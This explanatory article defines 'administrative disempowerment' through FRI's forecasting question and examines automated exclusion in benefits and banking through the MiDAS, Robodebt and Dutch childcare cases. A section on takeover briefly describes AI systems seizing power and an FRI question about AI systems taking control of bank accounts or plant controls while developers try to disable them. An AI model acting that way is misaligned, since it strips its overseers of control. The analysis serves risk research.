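# Administrative disempowerment by AI: restrictions on money, voting, travel, internet access, housing and work

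## What the term means and where it comes from

Administrative disempowerment occurs when AI systems shut large numbers of people across a country out of an important administrative domain, such as banking or voting. An administrative domain is any part of life that depends on somebody's records and permissions, from bank accounts and electoral rolls to passports and tenancies. The same kind of exclusion can happen to one person. For example, a bank's software might scan accounts for signs of financial crime and wrongly flag a customer. The bank freezes her account, so she cannot spend her wages and her rent payment fails. The bank's staff can neither tell her why the software flagged her nor lift the block.

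Software already helps make such decisions. American health insurers use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, including for people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the practice has life-and-death implications for about thirty million people. Health coverage is outside the domains included in the term, which is therefore much narrower than "harm from automated decisions".

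Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use predictions, coined the term. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term events that would help people judge whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One of these events is titled "Administrative disempowerment warning shot" and has the code CX30. A warning shot is a harmful event short of catastrophe that changes how likely people think catastrophe is. CX30, "the FRI question" from here on, contains the only precise definition of the term.

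### Forecasting questions and their resolution

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with written criteria for later judging whether it happened. Forecasters answer it with a probability. The judgment, called the question's resolution, can be yes, no or void. A question is void if its criteria no longer fit the world. For example, McCaslin and colleagues took a question about limits on computing power in the United States from the forecasting platform Metaculus for comparison. It resolves as "ambiguous" if no state holds more than half of the country's 2022 territory, with its capital inside it.

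Turning a loose idea into such a question is called operationalization. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", interpretability being the study of what goes on inside AI models. Two people could agree on every fact about the field in 2030 and still disagree about whether the progress was "major". Written criteria settle the disagreement by replacing the idea with something more definite, which may leave out part of what it meant. This matters for administrative disempowerment because somebody who asks whether it has happened yet may want to know whether an event satisfies FRI's criteria, or whether the thing that worried FRI's interviewee has come about, and the two can have different answers.

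### Twenty-four interviews and seventy-five questions

FRI worked on the study from May 2022 to October 2023. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-term questions. They found the experts through recommendations, starting with their funders and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%; the median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had said 3%. McCaslin and colleagues did not expect the sample to represent AI experts at large, and say it didn't need to because they were testing the method. Still, the term comes from people who were unusually worried about extinction and were looking for early signs of it, and scholars of banking, elections or housing would probably have defined it differently.

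Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for the "ultimate question", which FRI defined as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The next step was to brainstorm events that could happen by some early date, often 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best candidate, added detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event had occurred. Interviewer and interviewee then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually two. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is the "conditional tree" of the study's title. FRI offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to one of the highest-value questions.

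"Value" here means value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her belief about a larger one. An event that would greatly change her belief still has little value of information if she thinks it is almost impossible. Question writers who want a high score therefore have a reason to avoid events that are too improbable.

A team of eight wrote the questions, because McCaslin and colleagues thought that having the interviewees do it would be a poor use of the experts' time. For each prompt (their word for an interviewee's rough idea), one writer drafted several versions, the rest of the team commented, and the person who had done the interview made the final decision. The team wanted to make each question easy to resolve while keeping as much of the original intent as they could. They also wanted to raise the value of information "by adjusting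 thresholds or removing elements" that made a yes or a no too certain. Finally, they tried to think of cases in which a question would resolve yes although the idea behind it had not come true, or no although it had.

The result was a set of 75 questions, though more than a dozen of them appear in the appendix as prompts marked "not completed" and never received criteria. A much shorter list went on to a longer survey. Among both superforecasters and experts, the FRI question was the most informative of those due by 2030, though one strong opinion in each group accounted for much of this result.

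### From the prompt to the five tests

The FRI question comes from a single interviewee, whom the study identifies only as CX. The prompt describes a warning shot in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative domain. CX's examples were a blacklist and a watchlist. The lockout must also cause significant harm, and the response to it must be insufficient, perhaps a "crappy workaround" or "security theater" (measures that look protective but protect nobody).

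In a later prompt, set in 2050, CX imagined AI systems controlling much of the physical world, with lethal results and again a feeble policy response. CX's prompt for 2070 was that no aligned artificial general intelligence exists, meaning no system that matches people across most intellectual work and reliably pursues what its makers intend. The administrative lockout is an early and comparatively mild sign on this path.

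FRI turned the 2030 prompt into five tests. The question resolves yes if events in any one country satisfy at least one of them by 2030.

| Test | What AI systems must do | Threshold | Duration | Figure FRI gave for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keep people from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets, or keep domestic entities from theirs | At least 1% of the population, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year or more | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; several Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
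| Voting | Stop citizens from casting a vote in a national election, or throw their votes out; liberal democracies only | At least 5% of citizens of voting age | One election | Disenfranchised felons make up about 2.5% of the US voting-age population |
| Movement | Restrict residents' movement through flight bans or other travel bans, or by revoking documents such as passports and driving licences | More than 3% of residents | At least 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
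| Internet access | Restrict access to the internet, or to parts or functions of it that are not illegal at the time | More than 10% of the population | At least 3 months | None |
| Housing or employment | Legally restrict access to housing or employment of a certain type or in a certain area | More than 5% of citizens | At least 1 year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

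The thresholds are high. In a country of ten million people, the answer would be yes if 100,000 people were cut off from their money for a year, more than 300,000 were under travel restrictions for three months, or more than a million were blocked from some part of the internet for three months. FRI set the voting threshold at twice the share of Americans who cannot vote because of a felony conviction, and the housing threshold at 25 times the share on a sex offender registry. FRI included the figures in the last column for scale and did not attribute any of them to AI.

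The bases of the percentages differ from row to row, which sometimes matters. For example, the movement threshold includes foreign residents, but the one for housing or employment includes only citizens. CX had referred to "some important administrative domain" without saying which, so the list of five is a choice, and it could have included welfare benefits, schooling or medical care.

### What the prompt lost

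Neither significant harm nor an insufficient response is a condition of the FRI question.

The thresholds and durations at least serve as a stand-in for harm. This works fairly well for the assets test, because when one person in a hundred cannot get at a significant part of their money for a year, a good deal of harm is more or less certain. It works much less well for the internet test. If an AI filter kept 11% of a population from a single lawful function of the internet, such as live video, for three months, that would meet the test, even though people might have suffered little more than annoyance.

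The FRI question has no substitute for CX's condition that the response be insufficient. Suppose a government discovers, after thirteen months, that a faulty AI system has frozen the accounts of 1% of its people. It restores the accounts the same day, pays compensation and scraps the system. The question still resolves yes, although the response was about as good as one could hope for at that stage. If a similar system in another country locks 0.9% of the population out of their accounts for a decade and officials do nothing, the assets test is not met, even though this case is surely closer to what CX describes.

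McCaslin and colleagues do not explain why they dropped these conditions, but they do say that when writing questions they sometimes removed conditions, which made the questions more probable and simpler for forecasters to read. That is the most likely explanation here. FRI could have written the condition into this question, as it did in the question for CX's 2050 prompt. That question requires AI systems to cause more than a million deaths that no human in nominal control intended. It also requires a panel of experts to judge, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. Such a panel costs money and adds a second way for the question to fail, and the writers may have thought it too much for a lesser event due by 2030.

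The omission makes a yes answer less informative. CX's idea combined a failure of technology with a failure to correct it. The second is arguably more alarming, because a society that notices a bad system and shuts it down has shown that it can. The FRI question covers only the first failure, so forecasters who rated it as a sign of danger had to guess whether the failure would be corrected.

### Other versions of the question

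The table above follows the full definition in the appendix of *Conditional Trees*. Many readers will know a shorter version, which appears in the executive summary and in the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The shorter version changes "a year or more" in the assets test to "over a year" and does not limit the voting test to liberal democracies. A rigged election in a dictatorship where AI systems threw out the votes would therefore count under the shorter version but not under the full one.

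FRI also put the question to the public on Metaculus and on Manifold, a site where users trade on the outcomes of questions. The Metaculus page for the whole series, *Conditional Trees* (2024), has a start date of 12 August 2024, the day FRI released its report. According to the introduction to Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, FRI had "only slightly edited" the questions. The thresholds and durations are the same, but three other things differ.

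The most important change is in the assets test. In FRI's report, the test covers only AI systems "deployed or contracted by an entity in that country", but the Manifold version omits these words. Suppose a payment company with no local partner runs an AI system from abroad that blocks 1% of a country's people from their savings for a year. This would count on Manifold but not under the report's wording, because nobody in the country deployed or contracted the system. Removing the restriction makes the assets test consistent with the other four, which never had it. That may be why it was removed, though FRI gave no reason.

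Manifold's version also resolves yes only if "credible sources report" one of the events by 2030. Whoever resolves the question can then rely on those reports, but an event that stays hidden until after the deadline doesn't count. If banks concealed a mass freeze in 2028 and journalists uncovered it in 2031, the question would resolve yes under the report's wording and no under Manifold's.

The title also changed, dropping "warning shot" and adding "AI-caused". It uses "before 2030", while both versions of the criteria use "by 2030", and a strict reader could take these deadlines to be a year apart. Metaculus uses the same title for its question, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, where the combined forecast of 16 people has stood at 7.9%. The figure on Manifold has stood at 34%.

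### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

One commenter on Manifold objected that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by the phrase, which "sounds more akin to the AI completely taking over a national government", by manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. This is a fair criticism of the name, because Americans call their government "the administration", and without "warning shot" in the title, a newcomer can't tell from it that the event is supposed to fall well short of catastrophe.

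Administrative disempowerment differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, distinguishes a takeover from a second danger, in which the humans who control AI systems use them to seize power. This would mean "the political disempowerment of almost all humans". Administrative disempowerment can happen without either. The government can stay in office and the banks can keep their owners. The AI system may be doing exactly what its deployer (the government, company or other body that put it to use) bought it to do, or it may be making mistakes, and it need not have goals of its own. It is disputed whether the term should cover a state that deliberately uses AI to shut its citizens out, but even that state held its power beforehand.

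FRI's list supports this reading, because it has a separate question about AI systems that try to gain power. That question covers cases where developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $5 million to build, after it has done something like taking control of a bank account, infiltrating the controls of a manufacturing plant or interfering with weapons. Both questions mention a bank account, but in the administrative disempowerment question the AI system keeps the owner out of the account rather than taking it over.

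The term is more easily confused with gradual disempowerment, which appeared a few months after FRI's report and has become much better known. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without an abrupt takeover. They write that as AI replaces human labour and thought, the means by which people steer these systems, including voting and consumer choice, grow weaker. David Duvenaud, a co-author, illustrated the idea in an interview with Robert Wiblin using the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly had no part in an enormous new source of wealth, and kings went from holding absolute power to being figureheads.

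In gradual disempowerment, humanity as a whole loses its hold on its institutions. People keep their formal rights, but those rights come to matter less, much as the aristocrats lost power without anyone barring them from their estates. The process has no specific date or list of victims. Administrative disempowerment happens to particular people, who could in principle be counted. They lose access to a particular thing from a definite date, often temporarily, while everyone else may carry on as before.

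In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, every citizen might still cast a ballot and every vote might be counted correctly, but the result would make little difference to what the state does. That would not count as disempowerment under FRI's voting test. The test would be met if an AI system wrongly struck 5% of voters off the rolls before a single election, even if officials repaired the rolls the following month and elections in that country still decided who governs.

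## How an automated system denies people access

Automated systems wrongly remove voters from the rolls and lock customers out of their bank accounts through much the same process. An organisation links records to a person, a rule or model flags that person, and the flag triggers a restriction. The person may or may not receive notice or have someone hear an appeal. An error at one step does little lasting harm if a later step catches it, so mass exclusion usually takes several failures in a row.

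The best-documented failures come from public benefits, which FRI's five tests leave out, but banks and election offices follow the same steps. In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS checked unemployment insurance claims for fraud, and between October 2013 and August 2015 it issued many fraud findings with no human involved. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2015 to 2019 demanded that welfare recipients repay money that many of them did not owe. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

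### Linking records to a person

The system combines data from employers, tax offices, banks and other bodies into a single file on a person. The file may describe the wrong person or lack something important. It can mislead even when every record in it is correct, as happened under Robodebt.

Australian welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office supplied figures for the whole year. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the Department of Human Services divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the recipient's reports. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and spend the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of wages while on benefits, and the system raises a debt against her. Averaging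 is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but few of them need unemployment benefits.

MiDAS had a similar fault. Its "income-spreading" formula averaged a quarter's wages over the weeks for which people claimed, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. This averaging caused 72% of the 6,872 findings that the state had overturned by then in one batch of cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 7.5%, the agency received the relevant information only after the decision. Because of a fault in importing data, the system also often accused people on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

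### Raising the flag

A fixed rule is a condition that somebody wrote down in advance. MiDAS ran on such rules. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a lawsuit by Michigan residents, a federal appeals court described "logic trees" that led to a finding of fraud after certain events, such as failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain answers to a multiple-choice question. Anyone who can read a fixed rule can check it. The rule also treats everyone in the same position alike, so a bad one harms all of them.

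Developers train a classifier on past cases with known outcomes. It learns patterns that separate those outcomes, then gives each new case a score. The deployer chooses the score above which a case needs attention. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the Dutch risk classification model as scoring benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

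A classifier can score people on traits that are linked more to being poor or foreign than to making mistakes. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the Dutch model's 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000. The checks therefore fell mainly on low-income households, though the figure doesn't measure how many of their applications contained errors. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* reports that the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully processing applicants' nationality.

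A newer type of system, the language-model agent, combines the kind of AI behind chatbots with permission to act through other software. An agent could read a claimant's file, write to her, interpret her reply and then change the status of her account. It can handle free text that a fixed rule can't, but it may also misread the text or invent a fact, then base its later actions on the mistake. It may also treat two people with nearly identical files differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of human oversight assume that a person receives a classifier's output. An agent may have taken a dozen actions before anyone sees a result.

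If AI means software that learns from data, only the Dutch case involved AI. Robodebt used only division and comparison, and MiDAS followed rules that people had written. The Dutch model only selected applications for scrutiny, and the parliamentary inquiry blamed the government for acting illegally, along with the MPs and journalists who had hyped fraud. Calling these cases AI disasters stretches the term, but they are good evidence of what happens when an organisation acts on a machine's output without checking it.

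### From flag to restriction

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if it only tells somebody where to look. The Dutch tax authority used a fairly simple model to choose which VAT refund claims to check. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Data-driven selection of tax returns by the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* (2019), the model raised the share of checks that found errors from 17% to 34%, worth about €60 million a year. Two-thirds of the selected returns were still fine, but a tax inspector looked at them before correcting anything, so a false positive (a person the system flags even though the ground for flagging does not apply) mostly just took up some time.

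Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was enough to trigger a demand for an explanation. The royal commission, a public inquiry, found that the department "did nothing by way of investigation of discrepancies" first, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). In Michigan, a fraud finding became final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. She then lost her eligibility and faced repayment and penalties. For the four plaintiffs who remained in *Cahoo*, the loss came months or years later, when the state denied them new benefits, intercepted their tax refunds or garnished their wages.

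A restriction in one domain can also spread to others. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ruled only on unemployment benefits, but landlords and lenders acted on the consequences. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt, or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. Some kept failing credit checks for years.

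### Notice and appeal

Notice works if the right person learns what she is accused of in time to answer. In Michigan, failing to reply counted against the accused person, so a questionnaire sent to an old address could lead to a finding of fraud. The state's auditor and the US Department of Labor later raised problems including the vagueness of the fraud notices.

Eight years after the benefits scandal broke, the Dutch are still arguing about who received notice. In its compensation scheme, the government counted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their payments without a "stop letter", because they had had no chance to prove their innocence. It paid at least €30,000 each to 44,000 people. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), relaying an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that at least 20,000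 of them were not victims. NRC had spoken to seven people close to the matter, and government auditors had confirmed that records of the letters existed and were accurate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said it couldn't tell without reassessing every file.

An appeal lets people put their own evidence before somebody who can overturn the decision, but it does not help those who cannot produce the evidence or who never appeal. Joel Townsend of Monash Law Clinics said in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that Robodebt "effectively shifted the onus" of proving a debt onto the recipient. The royal commission thought that some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt.

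A low number of appeals does not show that an automated system works, as Michigan's unemployment fraud cases illustrate. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total, while another 62,784 went unappealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). When the state reviewed the unappealed cases on its own initiative, it reversed most of them.

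Sometimes people have no way to appeal. The Dutch tax authority also kept a list of possible fraudsters, called FSV, with data on about 250,000 people. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody could get off it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

### Error rates and remedies

In its completed review, the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone. The best-known figure, a 93% error rate, comes from a partial review covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended fraud. Many of them still owed money, though not the penalties for fraud.

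Robodebt has no comparable error rate because its averaging method was unlawful. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A first class action settlement followed in 2021. The Federal Court approved a second on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

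| Case | Design | Scale | Known errors | Remedy | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | 49,910 people with fraud findings | 85% of computer-only findings reversed; 44% of those that also went to an investigator | $20.8 million in refunds; $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in 2024 | Michigan Talent Investment Agency; Carr |
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed formula | 526,000 people with debt notices | No single rate; unlawful method | About A$112 million in compensation in 2022; A$475 million more from the 2026 settlement | Information Age; Services Australia |
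| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Trained classifier selecting cases for scrutiny | Tens of thousands of parents | Disputed | At least €30,000 each for 44,000 people | Dutch News; NL Times |

These remedies took years, and by then people had lost homes or taken out loans to pay debts that did not exist. The Australian inquiry linked at least three suicides to Robodebt, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

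### A worked example

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and 0.1% of them (50,000 people) are doing something a system is designed to detect, such as laundering money. The system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

- Correct flags: 90% of 50,000 = 45,000
- False positives: 1% of 49,950,000 = 499,500
- All flags: 544,500, or 1.09% of adults

About 92% of the flags are wrong. Innocent people outnumber the targets by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. For just half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of innocent people.

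Now suppose that each flag freezes a bank account at once, that all the flags arrive together, and that staff review 5,000 of them a week. After a year they have done 260,000 reviews. Another 284,500 people, or 0.57% of adults, are still locked out and waiting. (The reviewers will also have confirmed about 21,500 correct flags, which brings the total still locked out to roughly 306,000, or 0.61%.)

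The system doesn't meet the one-year duration in FRI's assets test, because too few people are still locked out by the end of the year. The number initially locked out passes the test's 1% threshold if we count only adults. But FRI's test uses the whole population, and the share would fall below 1% if the country had more than about 4.5 million children. The system is still terrible, because almost half a million innocent people lose their accounts and the last of them waits more than two years for a review.

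With the same software and error rate, whether the system passes the test depends heavily on how many reviewers the deployer hires. At about 930 reviews a week or fewer, more than 1% of adults would still be locked out after a year.

Real backlogs do get this large. In Michigan, the number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). After the pandemic, in December 2022, the state's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, and the number of cases is not the number of people affected, but the total is large for a state of about ten million residents.

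### Why human review often misses errors

Michigan's experience suggests that reviewers also make mistakes, though the example assumes they don't. The computer had referred 22,589 of the unappealed cases to an investigator for further review or action, and the state still reversed 44% of the fraud findings in those cases. The reversal rate was much higher, at 85%, for findings made by the computer alone, but the referred cases may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the comparison.

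One reason is that reviewers may apply the same bad rule as the machine. After Michigan handed all fraud decisions back to its staff, a lawyer for the plaintiffs told Metro Times that the agency still followed many of the same abusive standards, but now through individuals. An investigator who believes averaging wages is a proper test for fraud will confirm the flags that averaging produces.

Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured it among 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps but don't rule on the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group saw only the questions, while 94 caseworkers also saw what looked like a chatbot's suggestions.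 The researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying their accuracy from 53% to 100%.

The control group got 49% of the questions right, and caseworkers who saw suggestions did 21 percentage points better on average. Gosciak and colleagues also compared the effects of correct and incorrect suggestions on 35 mostly harder questions, on which the control group scored 38%. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, while an incorrect one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group got right, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right alone.

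They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They often ignored correct advice as well, so the problem was more that they couldn't tell when to trust the chatbot than that they obeyed it blindly. They didn't slow down to check its suggestions either, since the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

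The experiment is limited because only four of the 35 questions were easy, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and no real client stood to lose anything. Gosciak and colleagues kept the inattentive participants in the main results because they thought real caseworkers are distracted too, which seems reasonable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI system's suggested labels were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work. Overturning a flag also takes extra work in many offices, where a reviewer can confirm it with one click but must write a justification to reject it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

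Automation bias isn't universal, however. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that the workers were unlikely to change their decisions to fit a risk score, because they thought it put too much weight on the past and missed the context. In a social policy field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), human oversight of an algorithm made decisions more efficient and more equitable.

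These findings are compatible, because a child welfare worker may have met the family and know things that the model doesn't. Someone reviewing 200 frozen accounts a day has little beyond the file and the flag, so automation bias is probably a greater danger there. In the worked example, 5,000 reviews a week would reach about 238,500 wrongly flagged people in a year. Even at that rate, if the reviewers freed fewer than one in five of them, more than 1% of adults would stay locked out for the full year.

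The human reviewer's role also affects which errors they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and checks overall results. Approving each decision protects individuals from isolated mistakes, but someone checking overall results is more likely to notice a fault like wage averaging, which looks reasonable in any single file and stands out only across thousands.

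### The case for automation

Administrators who want to automate can reply that people do this work badly too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the United States. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a ruling on their disability appeals, and an estimated 7% died waiting. About 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. Outcomes can also depend on which official gets the file. A person who waits two years for money she is owed is also denied access, so software that shortened the wait would reduce exclusion. In the worked example, doubling the pace of review would clear the backlog in about 54 weeks instead of 109.

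It is less clear whether AI delivers this. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A language model suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and the officials edited them. All eight liked the tool, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers who did not know which drafts had AI help saw no clear difference in quality.

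The trial provided some evidence of greater consistency. Two officials whose drafts had been worse than their colleagues' caught up when they used the model, which they said often helped them find new topics, but two people is a very small sample. The reviewers also tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the state had actually sent, by 54% to 31%, though on only 90 comparisons. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the officials in the trial were unusually skilled or working under unusually good conditions, and that the tool would help more in a crisis with many new staff. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. In a separate 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use a chatbot less as time went on, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

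Both randomised experiments tested tools that help a person prepare advice or ask better questions, so they provide little support for software that restricts people by itself. American agencies already use software for more than assistance. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes how AI and other algorithmic systems determine eligibility and allocate care, which can ruin people's credit and worsen their health. *Inescapable AI*, a report by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, counts 42 million low-income Americans whom automated decisions could affect in the food stamp programme alone. But the report defines AI broadly, and the figure covers everyone exposed to such systems, most of whom may never be wrongly denied benefits.

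Whether an automated system denies people access depends a lot on what the deployer pays for. Schneier on Security describes a programme in which the US agency that runs Medicare financially rewards vendors for using AI to reject "wasteful" requests for treatment. The agency could have used the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster. If a vendor earns money from each refusal, it has little reason to look for requests it wrongly refused.

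## Frozen bank accounts and assets

Banks have a legal duty to look for criminals among their customers, and they often block the accounts of those they suspect. FRI's assets test covers such blocks when AI systems impose them on a large scale and they last at least a year.

### From a check to a blocked account

In Britain, a bank must verify who its customers are and keep checking afterwards, according to *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the country's banks. If the bank can't complete these checks, it must stop the customer's transactions and refuse or close the account. People can fail the checks for innocent reasons. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) mentions applicants whom banks turned away because they had no common proof of address, such as a utility bill.

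Sanctions screening software compares the names of customers and payees with official lists of people and companies that banks may not serve, and flags possible matches. Real matches are rare, so few of these alerts can be correct. In 2019/20, firms reporting to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority confirmed 2,191 matches among customers and 5,438 among payments.

Transaction monitoring checks payments for suspicious patterns. For example, a student who normally receives £200 a week might receive £9,000 and send it to three strangers within minutes. A fixed rule could flag any account that forwards most of a large deposit within an hour. A trained classifier could instead score the payment by how closely it resembles past laundering cases.

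Machine learning can also help with the other checks, by comparing a selfie with a passport photo or judging whether two spellings represent the same name. Nobody seems to know how often it determines the outcome. In 2023, the FCA wrote that firms were increasingly using AI to detect financial crime, and that the regulator was still working to understand how this affected firms' decisions about accounts.

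Flags normally go to the bank's staff, who discard most of them without reporting them to the authorities. In 2024/25, British banks and building societies recorded 1,684,712 internal reports of suspected money laundering from employees and automated systems, according to the FCA. Their reporting officers passed 620,872 of these, or 37%, to the National Crime Agency.

A bank that suspects a payment involves laundering must ask the agency for consent before making it. The agency has seven days to decide. If it refuses, the police have 31 days to act, which a court can extend to 186. This procedure can therefore hold money for about 193 days, just over half the time FRI's test requires. Banks made only 32,821 such requests in 2024/25. A court's restraint order can block money for longer, and banks had 9,950 of these orders in effect at the end of the year, but a judge decides whether to issue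 them.

Banks can also suspend an account on their own authority, for instance because they suspect fraud. They must lift the suspension as soon as practicable once the reason for it no longer applies. The FCA expects them to investigate in a "reasonable time", which is not a fixed limit.

### Why banks may not explain themselves

A British bank must normally tell a customer why it is suspending her account, either beforehand or immediately afterwards. The main exception is when the explanation would be "tipping off". Once a bank has reported its suspicions, it is an offence to reveal this to the customer in a way that could prejudice an investigation. The ban is meant to stop launderers from moving the money or destroying evidence. Monzo's *Our response to the BBC Watchdog report* (2019), in which the online bank defended its account blocks, told customers that it wasn't allowed to give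 the reason.

The rule makes sense when the customer is a launderer, but an innocent customer can't rebut a suspicion nobody has described to her. She can complain to the bank, which usually has eight weeks to reply, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can see the confidential evidence and can order the bank to pay compensation or reopen the account. According to *Locked out*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, accounts are very rarely reopened even when a complaint succeeds.

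### Why banks block too many accounts

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged customer is a criminal, *M* the cost to the bank of missing a criminal, and *W* the cost to the bank of wrongly blocking an innocent customer. Blocking the account is cheaper for the bank when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose that missing a criminal costs the bank 100 times as much as losing an innocent customer. It should then block anyone whose chance of being a criminal is above 1/101, or about 1%. The figure of 100 is invented, but it shows how a bank can be wrong about nearly everyone it blocks and still be acting in its own interest. (The previous section's worked example showed how easily innocent people come to dominate the flags.)

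When a bank makes a wrong decision, most of the harm falls on the customer, who may miss a rent payment, while the bank loses only one account. The FCA's 2024 review found that some firms turned away or dropped customers because of the cost of extra checks or a general concern about the group they belonged to. In 2023, the regulator said it would not be appropriate to take enforcement action against a bank that had followed the law on financial crime.

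Complaints put little extra pressure on banks. The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023–24 and upheld 36%, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. In the same year, banks ended 408,218 customer relationships because of financial crime, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). That is fewer than one complaint per hundred relationships ended, even though the complaints also cover closures for other reasons.

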